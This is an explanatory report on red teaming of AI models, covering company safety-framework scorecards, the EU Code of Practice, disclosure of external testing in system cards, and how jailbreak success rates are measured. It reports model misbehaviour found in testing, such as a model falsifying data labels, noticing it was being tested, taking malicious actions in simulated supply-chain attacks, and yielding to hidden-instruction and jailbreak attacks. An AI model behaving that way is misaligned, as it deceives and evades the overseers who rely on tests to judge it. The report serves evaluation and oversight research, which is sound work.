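In a study at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for merely acknowledging it and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative ones such as "we may consider". Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

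No company scored above 10% on identifying unknown risks, which the study treats as the job of open-ended red teaming. Amazon and the Abu Dhabi company G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve companies stated that it aimed to discover new categories of risk or new routes to harm, and none offered another process for doing so.

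A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but at most 10% on unknown risks, because none of them has a good practice in that area.

Some frameworks also have criteria for including risks that a newly discovered risk would struggle to meet. OpenAI and Meta include a risk only if, among other things, they can measure it, and no test exists yet for a danger that has just been found. Cohere leaves out the risk of AI systems acting on their own or copying themselves, partly because research on it is immature, and the same reasoning would exclude a risk nobody has studied.

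The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published more detailed scores for five companies in July 2025. A company's own work counted for 70% of its score for open-ended red teaming, and work by third parties counted for 30%. For internal work, the institute assessed the testers' expertise and the method, including the testers' time, resources and access to the model. For third-party work, it assessed the testers' expertise, resources and access, and whether the company promised not to interfere with the findings.

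OpenAI got 10% for its internal testers' expertise and 10% for the resources it gives third parties. It got nothing on the other three points, so its score was:

70% × (30% × 10%) + 30% × (33% × 10%) ≈ 3%

The other four companies got nothing on any point, although some did well on risk modelling.

| Company | Covering known risks | Open-ended red teaming | Risk modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30% | 0% | 41% |
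| OpenAI | 30% | 3% | 36% |
| Google DeepMind | 18% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 13% | 0% | 69% |
| xAI | 13% | 0% | 1% |

These scores put little pressure on companies to improve. Open-ended red teaming counts for a fifth of the risk identification score, which is a quarter of the total, so even an exemplary programme would add only 5 points out of 100.

The two scorecards use very similar headings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be. The exact figures also call for some caution, because Meta got 69% for risk modelling from the Future of Life Institute but 41% from Stelling and colleagues, and the difference may come partly from the scoring. The near-zero results for unknown risks are harder to attribute to scoring, because every company on both lists got them.

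Stelling and colleagues' median excludes companies without a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only twelve companies with published policies by December 2025, the same twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (November 2025) also covers the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but it concerns how companies reduce risks rather than how they find them.

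In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues had scored. Meta published a new version of its framework in April, and xAI did so in June. Meta uses workshops to look for risks its framework does not list, but these are not red teaming. xAI added one risk, which it took from the EU's Code of Practice rather than finding it through testing.

### Written promises and actual practice

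A company that scores 0% may still look for unknown risks. OpenAI scored almost nothing, yet it has given outside testers open-ended instructions for years. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues were unsure whether to credit this, because the work could have been a single experiment that Anthropic later dropped. They scored only the frameworks, and acknowledge that this may underrate companies that do more than their frameworks describe.

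A company can also fail to do what it promised. xAI's framework contained a commitment to share evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document much like a system card. The study also checks only whether a promise exists and does not assess its quality, so a company could raise its score by committing to open-ended red teaming and then assigning only three employees to it for one afternoon.

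The scores also depend on the choice of criteria, which Stelling and colleagues took from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues. Campos co-wrote both papers. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues describe the criteria as an aspiration drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their methods. The study includes quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check the grading.

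A company cannot promise to find a risk it has not thought of, but it can promise to search for one. It could commit to a number of hours, a mix of testers and the use of a model version without safeguards, and name the person who must act on the findings. Putting this commitment in writing also makes it harder to cancel the exercise quietly when a release is running late.

### Where the EU Code puts open-ended testing

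The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the companies' own policies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The chapter assumes that only about 5 to 15 developers will have to deal with such risks under the AI Act.

Under Measure 2.1, a company that signs the Code first identifies risks through a structured process. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using sources such as research, past incidents, interviews and what it knows about its own model and similar ones. It then decides which of these risks are systemic. Cyber offence and the other three areas that companies usually monitor always count as systemic. Under Measure 2.2, the company writes scenarios for each systemic risk.

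Open-ended testing comes later, in Measure 3.2, when the company analyses each risk it has identified. The tests must include some open-ended testing, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Red teaming is only one of the suggested methods, so a company could do this testing another way.

Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling, the Code's name for threat modelling. The company must build on its scenarios and take into account what it learned during the analysis, including from the open-ended tests.

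Suppose testers studying cyber offence find that a model breaks into a company's network by persuading a receptionist over the phone. The model's developer had already listed cyber offence as a risk but had not identified this route. Measure 3.3 of the Code requires the developer to consider the finding in its risk model. No company in Stelling and colleagues' study scored above 10% for having a way to do this, so the Code goes much further than the companies' own policies in dealing with missing routes.

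The Code also covers the practical conditions that the Future of Life Institute looked for. Testing teams get enough computing power and staff and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for testing.

The Code's guidance on expertise suits targeted testing better than open-ended red teaming. Under the Code, teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing. As evidence of that knowledge, it suggests a doctorate, a published test or three years' work in the field. A bookkeeper might notice something odd but would not qualify as an expert on cyber offence. These qualifications are only indicative, so a company could still invite her to join the specialists.

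### Can a finding get back onto the list?

A harm that is missing from the list is a harder case. For example, testers studying cyber offence might connect the model to other AI agents that run online shops and notice that the agents quietly agree to keep prices high. This has nothing to do with hacking, but it could harm consumers across Europe if millions of shops used such agents.

Several parts of the Code could lead the company to add price-fixing to its list.

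| Part of the Code | What it provides | Would it put price-fixing on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.1 | The list takes account of relevant information about the model | Yes, if the company reopens the list and counts the testers' notes as relevant |
| Commitment 3 | The steps of risk analysis "may need to be implemented recursively" | Not by itself, because this repeats the analysis of a listed risk, not the search for others |
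| Measure 1.2 | The results of lighter tests throughout the model's life can lead to a broader or full assessment | Possibly, if the agents do it again in one of those tests |
| Measure 4.2 | The company identifies risks again if it finds that the current ones are unacceptable, or soon will be | Only by luck, because the trigger would be a different risk |
| Measure 7.6 | The company updates its assessment if it has reason to think it is materially wrong, and usually every six months for its most capable models | Probably, but perhaps months later |

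The Code allows companies to use findings from open-ended tests to update their list of risks. Its definition of model evaluation supports this, since companies can use evaluations at every stage of risk assessment, including identification. But the Code has no explicit step in which companies review every unexpected finding from these tests and decide whether to add a risk to the list.

A company would find it hard to defend a narrow reading of Measure 3.2, in which the tests were only meant to improve its understanding of cyber offence. Signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the Code's purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks, and ignoring a serious new systemic risk would defeat that purpose. The company could more plausibly argue that price-fixing is not systemic, since the Code covers only risks that are specific to highly capable models, have a significant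 impact on the EU market and can spread widely. A small sample of odd behaviour is rarely enough to show whether a risk meets those conditions.

The Code lets a company skip some of the work, including outside evaluation, if a new model is similar to an older one that the company has already judged safe. One condition is that the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the risk. This condition also relies on foresight, so a company can easily meet it when a risk is unknown, and that risk is likely to be missed.

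The AI Office, which oversees the Code, could help by spotting risks that companies miss, because it can pass on information for the list. But when the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting warned that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier of AI development". They asked the Office to set up a foresight unit.

### A procedure written out in full

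METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has written an example policy for an imaginary developer, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*. An early version, which drew mainly on the Code's third draft, includes an explicit step in the form of a separate section on exploratory research and open-ended red teaming.

The imaginary developer invites experts and lay people from civil society, universities, security research and affected communities. If it cannot reach the people a model would affect, it finds suitable representatives. The testers are free to explore possible misuse, ways around safeguards and new sources of risk. Staff then record the findings, work out what they mean for systemic risk and add them to the risk assessment. Staff also use the findings to improve later tests and safeguards, and share them with the authorities where appropriate.

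If the imaginary developer's testers found the price-fixing, staff would have to consider it as a possible systemic risk even though the testers had been studying cyber offence. The company could still decide the danger was minor, but it would have to record that decision.

The Code requires rigorous evaluations with reproducible results, and a tester's single unexpected finding may not meet that standard. The early version also lets METR's imaginary developer use less rigorous tests for exploration if it labels them preliminary, explains their limits and follows them up with better ones. The developer cannot use them as the only basis for deciding that a risk is acceptable. A tester can therefore report the price-fixing after seeing it once, and others can measure later how often it happens.

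After the EU finished the Code, METR rewrote its example and dropped the separate section. The summary of the August 2025 edition still has a line about using open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour, but the summary of the November 2025 edition does not. The final Code mentions open-ended testing only briefly, which may explain the cuts. METR does not present any of the versions as its ideal policy, so the cuts don't show that it has lost interest in the method. They do suggest that a company could easily follow the Code's outline and still write a framework that hardly mentions unknown risks.

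### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, the framework must describe how the company manages risk, including when it uses a model only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

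The fines make the wording of a framework more important. Suppose one company promises 400 hours of open-ended red teaming for every major model, then stops after 200 to meet a release date. A rival says only that it "may consider" such testing, and does none. Only the first company has clearly broken its promise, even though it did more to search for unknown risks.

Such fines could discourage companies from making precise promises. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but see this as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. The near-zero scores suggest that companies were avoiding precise promises about unknown risks anyway.

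SB 53 could also encourage companies to promise more. The law, as quoted by METR, requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If open-ended red teaming became an accepted practice, companies would have to explain how they use it. Their frameworks show little sign of consensus so far, so the change would probably have to start with a standards body or with companies that follow the EU Code.

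## How are external red-team engagements reported?

The developer of the payments assistant has hired outsiders to test it, and a builder who is considering letting the assistant pay her bills wants to know what they found. The developer may summarise the work in its system card, in anything from one sentence to several pages. The testers may publish their own report. The developer may also send a fuller account to a regulator, which keeps it confidential. It is also possible that the builder never learns the testing took place.

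A developer and an external tester can both publish results from the same testing, and their accounts may differ. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI summarises AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks and reports that Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed. In its own report, AISI states that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs. The figures may come from different sets of simulations, but the system card describes the scenarios too briefly for a reader to tell.

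Other accounts are much shorter. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the same day as the card, cites "internal and external jailbreak testing" as part of the evidence that Astra is harder to misuse. It doesn't name the outside testers or say what they found, so readers have to follow its link to the card for those details.

### Outside testing under other names

A reader who searches a system card for "red teaming" may miss relevant work, because developers have several names for outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms:

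- **Independent evaluation.** An outside organisation studies a particular ability, such as hacking or deception, by its own methods. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave several organisations early versions of the model. Some could also read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.
- **Methodology review.** Outsiders check OpenAI's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results over several weeks.
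- **Subject-matter expert probing.** Specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and complete surveys about how it did. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, they made up their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help an expert and a novice.

In this post, OpenAI distinguishes expert probing from red teaming, which it describes as stress-testing specific safeguards and collecting data for new tests. This is narrower than the red teaming Ahmad and colleagues described a year earlier, which included open-ended exploration. The biology experts were in some ways like open-ended red teamers, because they chose what to try and used a version of the model that would answer any request. But OpenAI had chosen the subject, so an expert who noticed that the model gave bad legal advice might have had nowhere on the survey to report it.

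OpenAI also calls its independent evaluations "open-ended", meaning that the testers choose their methods. They still test a particular ability, so a report of "open-ended testing" may not mean that anyone looked for unknown risks.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by purpose. Confirmation checks the developer's work, for example by repeating its tests or examining whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. Robustness assessment examines the model's safety using different methods, including attacks on its safeguards. Supplementation adds skills or staff that the developer lacks.

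The purpose of an engagement affects how much reassurance a reader should take from its result. If a fraud specialist helps the payments developer write its tests, she is supplementing its team, and the developer would mislead the builder by presenting her work as an independent check on those tests.

### What a full report would contain

The Frontier Model Forum says a good assessment documents its methods clearly, reports its results comprehensively and discloses its limitations. For an external red team, ten items would cover most of what a reader needs. The table lists them for the payments assistant.

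| Item | What the report might contain |
|---|---|
| Who tested | A bookkeeper with 12 years' experience and two security specialists |
| Pay and independence | The developer paid each tester $9,000, whatever they found, and none of them owns shares in it |
| Model version | The version of 3 May, with the same safeguards that customers would get |
| Access | An invented firm's email and bank accounts, but no access to the model's chain of thought |
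| Time | Three weeks, or 240 hours in all |
| Scope | Anything the assistant does with email or money, but not the security of the login page |
| Method | A week of ordinary bookkeeping followed by two weeks of attacks, with 1,100 conversations in total |
| Findings and severity | Nine problems, two of them serious, with an example of each |
| What was fixed | Seven problems, which the testers checked again, while two minor ones remain |
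| Who controlled publication | The developer could remove customer data and attack instructions, and it removed one paragraph |

The meaning of each item depends on the others. Nine problems in 240 hours would be fairly reassuring if two of the testers were security specialists, but less so if the developer had since replaced the model. Without the number of conversations, readers could not work out how rare a problem the testers might have missed.

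A severity rating is useful only if readers know what it means. In its simulation of coding tasks, OpenAI rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Readers can see what OpenAI counted as serious, even if they think the definition is too lenient.

Reports also need to explain the scoring method, even for a test with fixed answers. OpenAI and SecureBio both tested Astra on SecureBio's questions about solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI reports a score of 55.8%, which rises to 63.1% if every refusal counts as a success. SecureBio reports 57.8% after leaving out the questions that Astra refused. The two runs may have differed in other ways too, but any one of these scores would be hard to interpret without knowing how refusals were counted.

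The gpt-oss review is a good example of how to report repairs. OpenAI said which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A red-team report could do the same for each finding, so that readers can tell which problems the developer has fixed and which it has decided to accept.

An open-ended exercise should also report where the testers looked without finding anything. Otherwise, the builder can't tell whether the assistant handled foreign invoices well or nobody tested them.

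### What the GPT-6 Astra system card discloses

The card has passages on the work of five outside testers: AISI, SecureBio, Gray Swan (which builds automated red-teaming tools), Apollo Research (which looked for deception and sabotage) and Irregular (a security lab). The table covers only those passages, and other parts of the card may fill some of the gaps.

| Tester | Subject | Version tested | Testing time | One result |
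|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Instructions hidden in material the model reads | With safeguards on | Not given | Estimated attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario |
| AISI | Out-of-scope attacks, sabotage of safety research and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning | Not specified | "Limited" for the work on monitoring | No sabotage of safety research unless prompted |
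| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final | Three days | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs |
| SecureBio | Biology | Two pre-release versions, one of which did not refuse requests, and two set-ups with safeguards | Not given | Highest score it had seen on its virology test |
| Irregular | Hacking | Not specified | Not given | 86 of 226 challenges solved on one set |

Apollo's passage gives the most information about the conditions of the work. It reports that there were six test environments and that Apollo could see the chain of thought on only two of the three days. It also includes Apollo's own view of the results, which changes their meaning considerably.

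In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of Astra's samples at one setting, and 51% at a higher one, its reasoning included a mention of being tested. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

OpenAI also published AISI's reservations, which makes the card more useful. AISI had tested only a small range of bad behaviour, and it could not finish testing whether people could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent. It also reported that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long hacking simulations, which could weaken monitoring that relies on them.

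The passages say much less about the relationship between OpenAI and the testers. They don't mention whether OpenAI paid the testers, who approved the text or whether OpenAI changed Astra because of the findings. Irregular is reporting the flaws Astra found to the people responsible for the affected software, but any resulting fixes would be to that software, not to Astra.

All five passages cover subjects chosen in advance. None describes testers with the freedom to look for any kind of harm, which the 41 experts who tested GPT-4 had to some extent. The passages are therefore better evidence about known risks than unknown ones.

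A system card can also change after publication. On 9 September, six days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected some health results because it had set up the tests wrongly. The card's change log records both revisions.

Developers arrange their system cards differently. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 has a short "External testing" section in its introduction, while OpenAI describes most outside testers in the chapters on the subjects they tested. Comparing the two companies therefore means searching both cards in full, because the length of an "External testing" section is a poor guide to how much outside testing took place.

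### Pay and permission to publish

OpenAI has given some of the missing information about its relationship with third-party assessors in general terms. It says it offers all of them compensation, in money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. It also says that no payment depends on the results.

That last rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a tester may still hope for another contract. A red-teaming firm that earns $5 million a year can risk losing a developer that provides $100,000 of it, but if the developer provides $4 million, a harsh report could put the firm out of business, even though no single fee depends on the findings.

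Outside assessors also sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says it does this to protect confidential information and check the facts. METR and Irregular have published reports on GPT-5 after such a review, and Apollo has published one on the earlier model o1.

OpenAI has also released excerpts from its contracts. One requires the tester to get written approval before publishing anything. The terms of the agreement are confidential, and so are the tester's results from any unreleased model.

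The definition of a non-public model includes individual versions, so once OpenAI releases a version, this reason for keeping its results confidential no longer applies. But results from a version without safeguards could remain confidential indefinitely, because OpenAI may never release it. Such versions are especially useful for finding unknown risks, so some of the most interesting findings may be among the hardest to publish.

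Under the more generous terms in another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years for everything except trade secrets, and researchers can publish non-commercial work on a publicly available version without OpenAI's approval. Two testers of the same model might therefore have different rights, and readers can't tell which terms applied unless the report includes them.

The excerpts show that OpenAI can block some publications, but not that it has done so. A sentence in each report on what the developer asked to remove would help, because readers cannot otherwise tell whether an error was corrected or a criticism was deleted.

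### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's Code of Practice deals with several of these problems, although most of the information goes to the AI Office. A signatory normally gives the Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. It can send the full report up to 15 business days later if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report.

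Under Measure 7.3, the report describes how the company ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and what access and other resources internal and outside testers had. The outside testers can send the details of their own access directly to the Office.

The company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. Random selection stops a company from choosing only its best examples. However, five samples will rarely contain an unusual failure. If Apollo had drawn five at random from its 10,000 runs, the chance of including at least one of the 17 with false labels would have been:

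1 − (1 − 0.0017)⁵ ≈ 0.8%

The Code partly solves this by also requiring any particular records that materially affect understanding of a risk. For open-ended red teaming, this second rule matters more than the first, because the valuable result may be a single strange conversation.

Measure 7.4 requires the company to attach any available reports from its independent outside evaluators, within the limits of existing confidentiality agreements. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and attaching a report does not mean the company endorses it. The company must also explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must show that an exception applied.

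One exception, in Appendix 3.5, covers a company that looks early for qualified evaluators and finds none. A public call open for 20 business days would count as a suitable search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Apollo had access to Astra for three days, well short of the 20 business days that Appendix 3.4 suggests for most testing. The two periods are not exactly comparable, because the Code's includes designing the tests and analysing the results, and Apollo may have done some of that before or after its access. Still, Apollo cited its short access as a reason for caution.

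Under the Code, an evaluator is "independent external" only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from the company's control in reaching conclusions. A paid red team is external in the ordinary sense but may not meet this definition. The Code does not specify what share of income makes a firm dependent, so a firm that earns $4 million of its $5 million income from one developer is a more doubtful case than one that earns $100,000 from that developer.

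Approval clauses may affect what evaluators conclude, even though a developer could argue that it controls only what they publish. An evaluator who expects the developer to reject a harsh conclusion may soften it before being asked to.

The Code limits this power for some evaluators. Measure 3.5 requires companies to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to a model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Models similar to one already judged safe are exempt. The company normally cannot delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. It can delay longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would make a systemic risk materially worse.

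The company also promises not to retaliate against these evaluators if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing private data and not threatening anyone with the findings. The Code sets no equivalent time limit for evaluators who work on a model before release.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, a company publishes a summary of its Model Report only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive information. The summary includes a high-level description of the results. The builder may therefore know that a detailed report exists but be unable to read what an outside tester wrote in it.

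### Standards, and the example of computer security

The Frontier Model Forum says the lack of technical standards leads assessors to design and analyse their studies inconsistently, which makes results difficult to compare. It would like standard ways to conduct, document and report assessments.

STREAM, published in 2025, proposes what developers should report about their tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemical and biological benchmarks. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 covers the conditions under which outside evaluators work, such as their independence and access. The two would complement each other, but a template designed for benchmarks needs changes before it suits open-ended red teaming. A red-team report has to explain how the testers' questions changed, because they can't all be described beforehand as a benchmark's can.

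In computer security, where reporting practices have had longer to develop, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The 30 business days in the EU Code, about six weeks, are less than half that.

Known software flaws get public reference numbers. When OpenAI describes how Astra failed to exploit one flaw and used another instead, it can give both numbers, and any specialist can look them up. A finding from an AI red team usually has no such number, so two companies may describe the same weakness in different words without anyone noticing that it is the same one.

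Disclosure deadlines don't transfer perfectly from software to AI. Publishing the details of a software flaw does little harm once most people have installed the fix. An AI developer may only be able to make a harmful response rarer, so the instructions for producing it could still work after the deadline.

An attack may also work on models from several companies. A tester who warns only one company and then publishes would leave the others exposed. AI testers therefore need a way to warn several developers at once, and a publication deadline that depends partly on how well the fixes work.

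### How much should stay secret?

The clearest reason to keep a report secret is that it could help an attacker. OpenAI developed three detailed scenarios for biological and chemical attacks and shared them with selected outsiders for feedback, but not with the public. It also keeps an internal report on Astra's safeguards, containing details that might help someone bypass them.

Keeping test questions private can also keep them useful for longer, because later models may learn the answers in training if the developer publishes them. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that earlier exposure to such flaws inflated the score.

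A developer may also refuse to share an unreleased model unless it can control what testers reveal. A confidential test is then better than none, because the developer can still fix what the testers find. Insiders can also catch mistakes in the tests themselves. In one of its own biology tests, OpenAI discovered that a label left in the test's software had let some early versions of the model work out how many answers were correct. Outsiders who missed a similar mistake could publish a false conclusion.

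Supporters of disclosure can reply that customers, researchers and other developers also need to know about the dangers. If the payments assistant lies to suppliers, other assistants may too, and their developers could check for this. Disclosure also makes it harder for a company to commission criticism and then ignore it.

Most of the ten items in a full report would not help an attacker. A criminal gains nothing from learning that a bookkeeper tested the assistant for three weeks or that the developer paid her $9,000. The exact methods and findings are the main danger, but a developer can still reveal a lot about them.

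OpenAI's account of its own hacking tests is a good example of a report that withholds some details but still informs readers. Its experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without giving it any ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the real product. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. OpenAI withheld the browser's name and the details of the attack, but reported how long the attack took, how much help Astra had and what was wrong with the first attempt.

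The possibility that a red teamer has made a mistake justifies letting the developer comment before publication, but not letting it block publication. If the payments developer thinks the bookkeeper misunderstood a payment, it can explain why, and she can correct the report or print the objection beside her finding.

Deletions made to protect commercial secrets are harder to assess, because outsiders can't easily judge whether they were necessary. A regulator with the full report could check, which is one advantage of the EU's approach. Where there is no regulator, the developer and testers could agree before testing starts what the developer may remove, and mark each deletion in the published version.

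A developer that must publish every embarrassing finding may hire fewer testers or give them less freedom. The EU Code reduces this risk by normally requiring outside evaluation, but a developer can still choose a narrow scope.

Readers also need to know about engagements that produced no public report. If a developer hires five teams and two find serious problems, it could publish only the other three reports and let readers think every outside team was satisfied. A public list of all five teams, drawn up before testing starts, would let readers ask about the two missing reports.

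## When can two attack success rates be compared?

The builder has narrowed her choice to two assistants, and both developers publish an attack success rate. The first reports that attackers achieved 4% of their goals, and the second reports 34%. The two assistants may still be equally easy to attack, because the first developer's testers tried each goal once, while the second's tried each goal ten times and counted it as achieved if any try worked. If every try has a 4% chance of working, ten tries will achieve a goal about 34% of the time.

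Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that published comparisons often have faults of this kind. They borrow ideas from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as how democratic a country is. Most of their examples are jailbreaks.

### What the rate estimates

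In one illustration, 65% of patients who take a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those who take the standard one. These figures describe the trial. Doctors who expect future patients to benefit too are making an inference, and calling the new treatment better also requires a judgement, since it might cost far more or have worse side effects. Doctors would reject the comparison if the researchers had counted survivors after two years in one group and after three in the other.

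An attack success rate also describes one set of tests, but readers use it to estimate something more general, namely the probability that attackers will get what they want. Chouldechova and colleagues write this probability as α (alpha). Its value depends on four choices:

- the goals attackers have, and how common each goal is
- the conditions they work under, such as whether they can practise on the model beforehand
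- the definition of success, which separates harmful responses from acceptable ones
- the rule for combining several tries at the same goal into one result

Two rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two values of α are worth comparing. Rates usually fail this condition when testers made the four choices differently. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its own α accurately. A rate can fail this condition if the testers' list of requests poorly represents what attackers might want, or if the judge misapplies the definition of success.

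A definition of attack success can be precise without being useful. Testers could count every response containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure and measure this perfectly without learning anything about safety. Most jailbreak studies treat refusal as the safe response, but Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question this assumption.

Running more tests doesn't fix such faults. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, point out that a success rate comes from one session and may differ in the next, so they suggest averaging several runs. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but it would not help the builder, because the averages would still be about 4% for one assistant and 34% for the other.

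### The best of 392 responses

Chouldechova and colleagues found a much larger mismatch in a study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues' own attack, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how a model chooses its words. The other, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The study reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

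Huang and colleagues collected 392 responses to each request, 8 under each of 49 settings. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. For the rival method, they ran 500 steps of the search and then collected a single response.

If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is:

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

The first method would almost always get credit for this request, and the second would almost never get it. (The calculation assumes that the scoring program always finds a successful response if there is one. Chouldechova and colleagues checked, and using the program instead of the judge to pick the response lowered the rate only modestly.)

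The new method may still be better, but the two numbers aren't enough to show that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which the other method also gets 392 tries, taken from the 500 strings it produced during its search.

They also tested how much the settings themselves mattered by collecting 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under every setting. With one response per request, the success rate on the 13B model stayed around 0.2 under nearly all the settings and rose only at the most random ones. When they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose steadily as the settings became more random.

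The explanation lies in how the successes are spread over the requests. If p is the chance that one try at a particular request succeeds, the two rates estimate different averages over all the requests:

One try: the average of p

K tries: the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If 20 of the 100 requests always work under one setting and the other 80 never do, the attack success rate is 20% whether the attacker gets one try or 49. If every request works 20% of the time under a more random setting, the rate is still 20% with one try but almost 100% with 49. Random settings helped the attackers in the experiment mainly because they gave many requests that could never work a small chance of working, which was enough for them to succeed eventually with repeated tries.

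Which average is more suitable depends on how many tries the attacker gets. A thief who can email the builder's assistant every day has many tries, so the second average describes the builder's risk better. If the assistant blocks a sender after one suspicious message, the first average may be closer. It is a mistake to compare two attacks or two models using a different kind of average for each.

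### Asking again as an attack

The same mismatch can make a sophisticated attack look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They made about 50 attempts per request with each method, but only one attempt with the plain request, without a jailbreak.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the plain requests 50 times each on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, and reached a success rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88, with a margin of error of 0.04, and most of the others below 0.6. Much of the methods' success may therefore have come from repeated attempts rather than clever attacks.

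Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, so by their own standard 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable either. They acknowledge this and expect the two judges to agree on most responses. They conclude only that anyone who presents a new jailbreak and allows it many tries should first show that it works better than asking the plain question the same number of times.

Readers often can't check for such mismatches, because researchers describe their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they publish. Even shared terms can have different meanings. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attack works, while others use it for the success rate of the single best attack. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the requests, the "Top-1" rate is 100% in the first sense and 10% in the second. Converting one rate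 into the other requires a detailed log of every attempt.

### Harmless requests on a harmful list

Even testers who count tries in the same way can choose their requests badly. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. Even without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories 80% or more did. The rates were this high either because the models were remarkably unsafe or because many of the requests were harmless.

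Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many harmless ones. The "adult content" category included questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how subscription websites work. A model can answer both without violating the policies under any reasonable reading.

They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with only one of them would clearly break the policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the requests began with "Can you", so a model could reply that it was able to help, or ask for details, without producing any campaign material.

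On this list, a model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine requests could get an attack success rate of 90%. Chu and colleagues reported a rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took this as evidence that jailbreaks got around OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. Their count of violations also depends on judgement, and a stricter reader who included all the borderline cases would count eight of the ten requests as violations.

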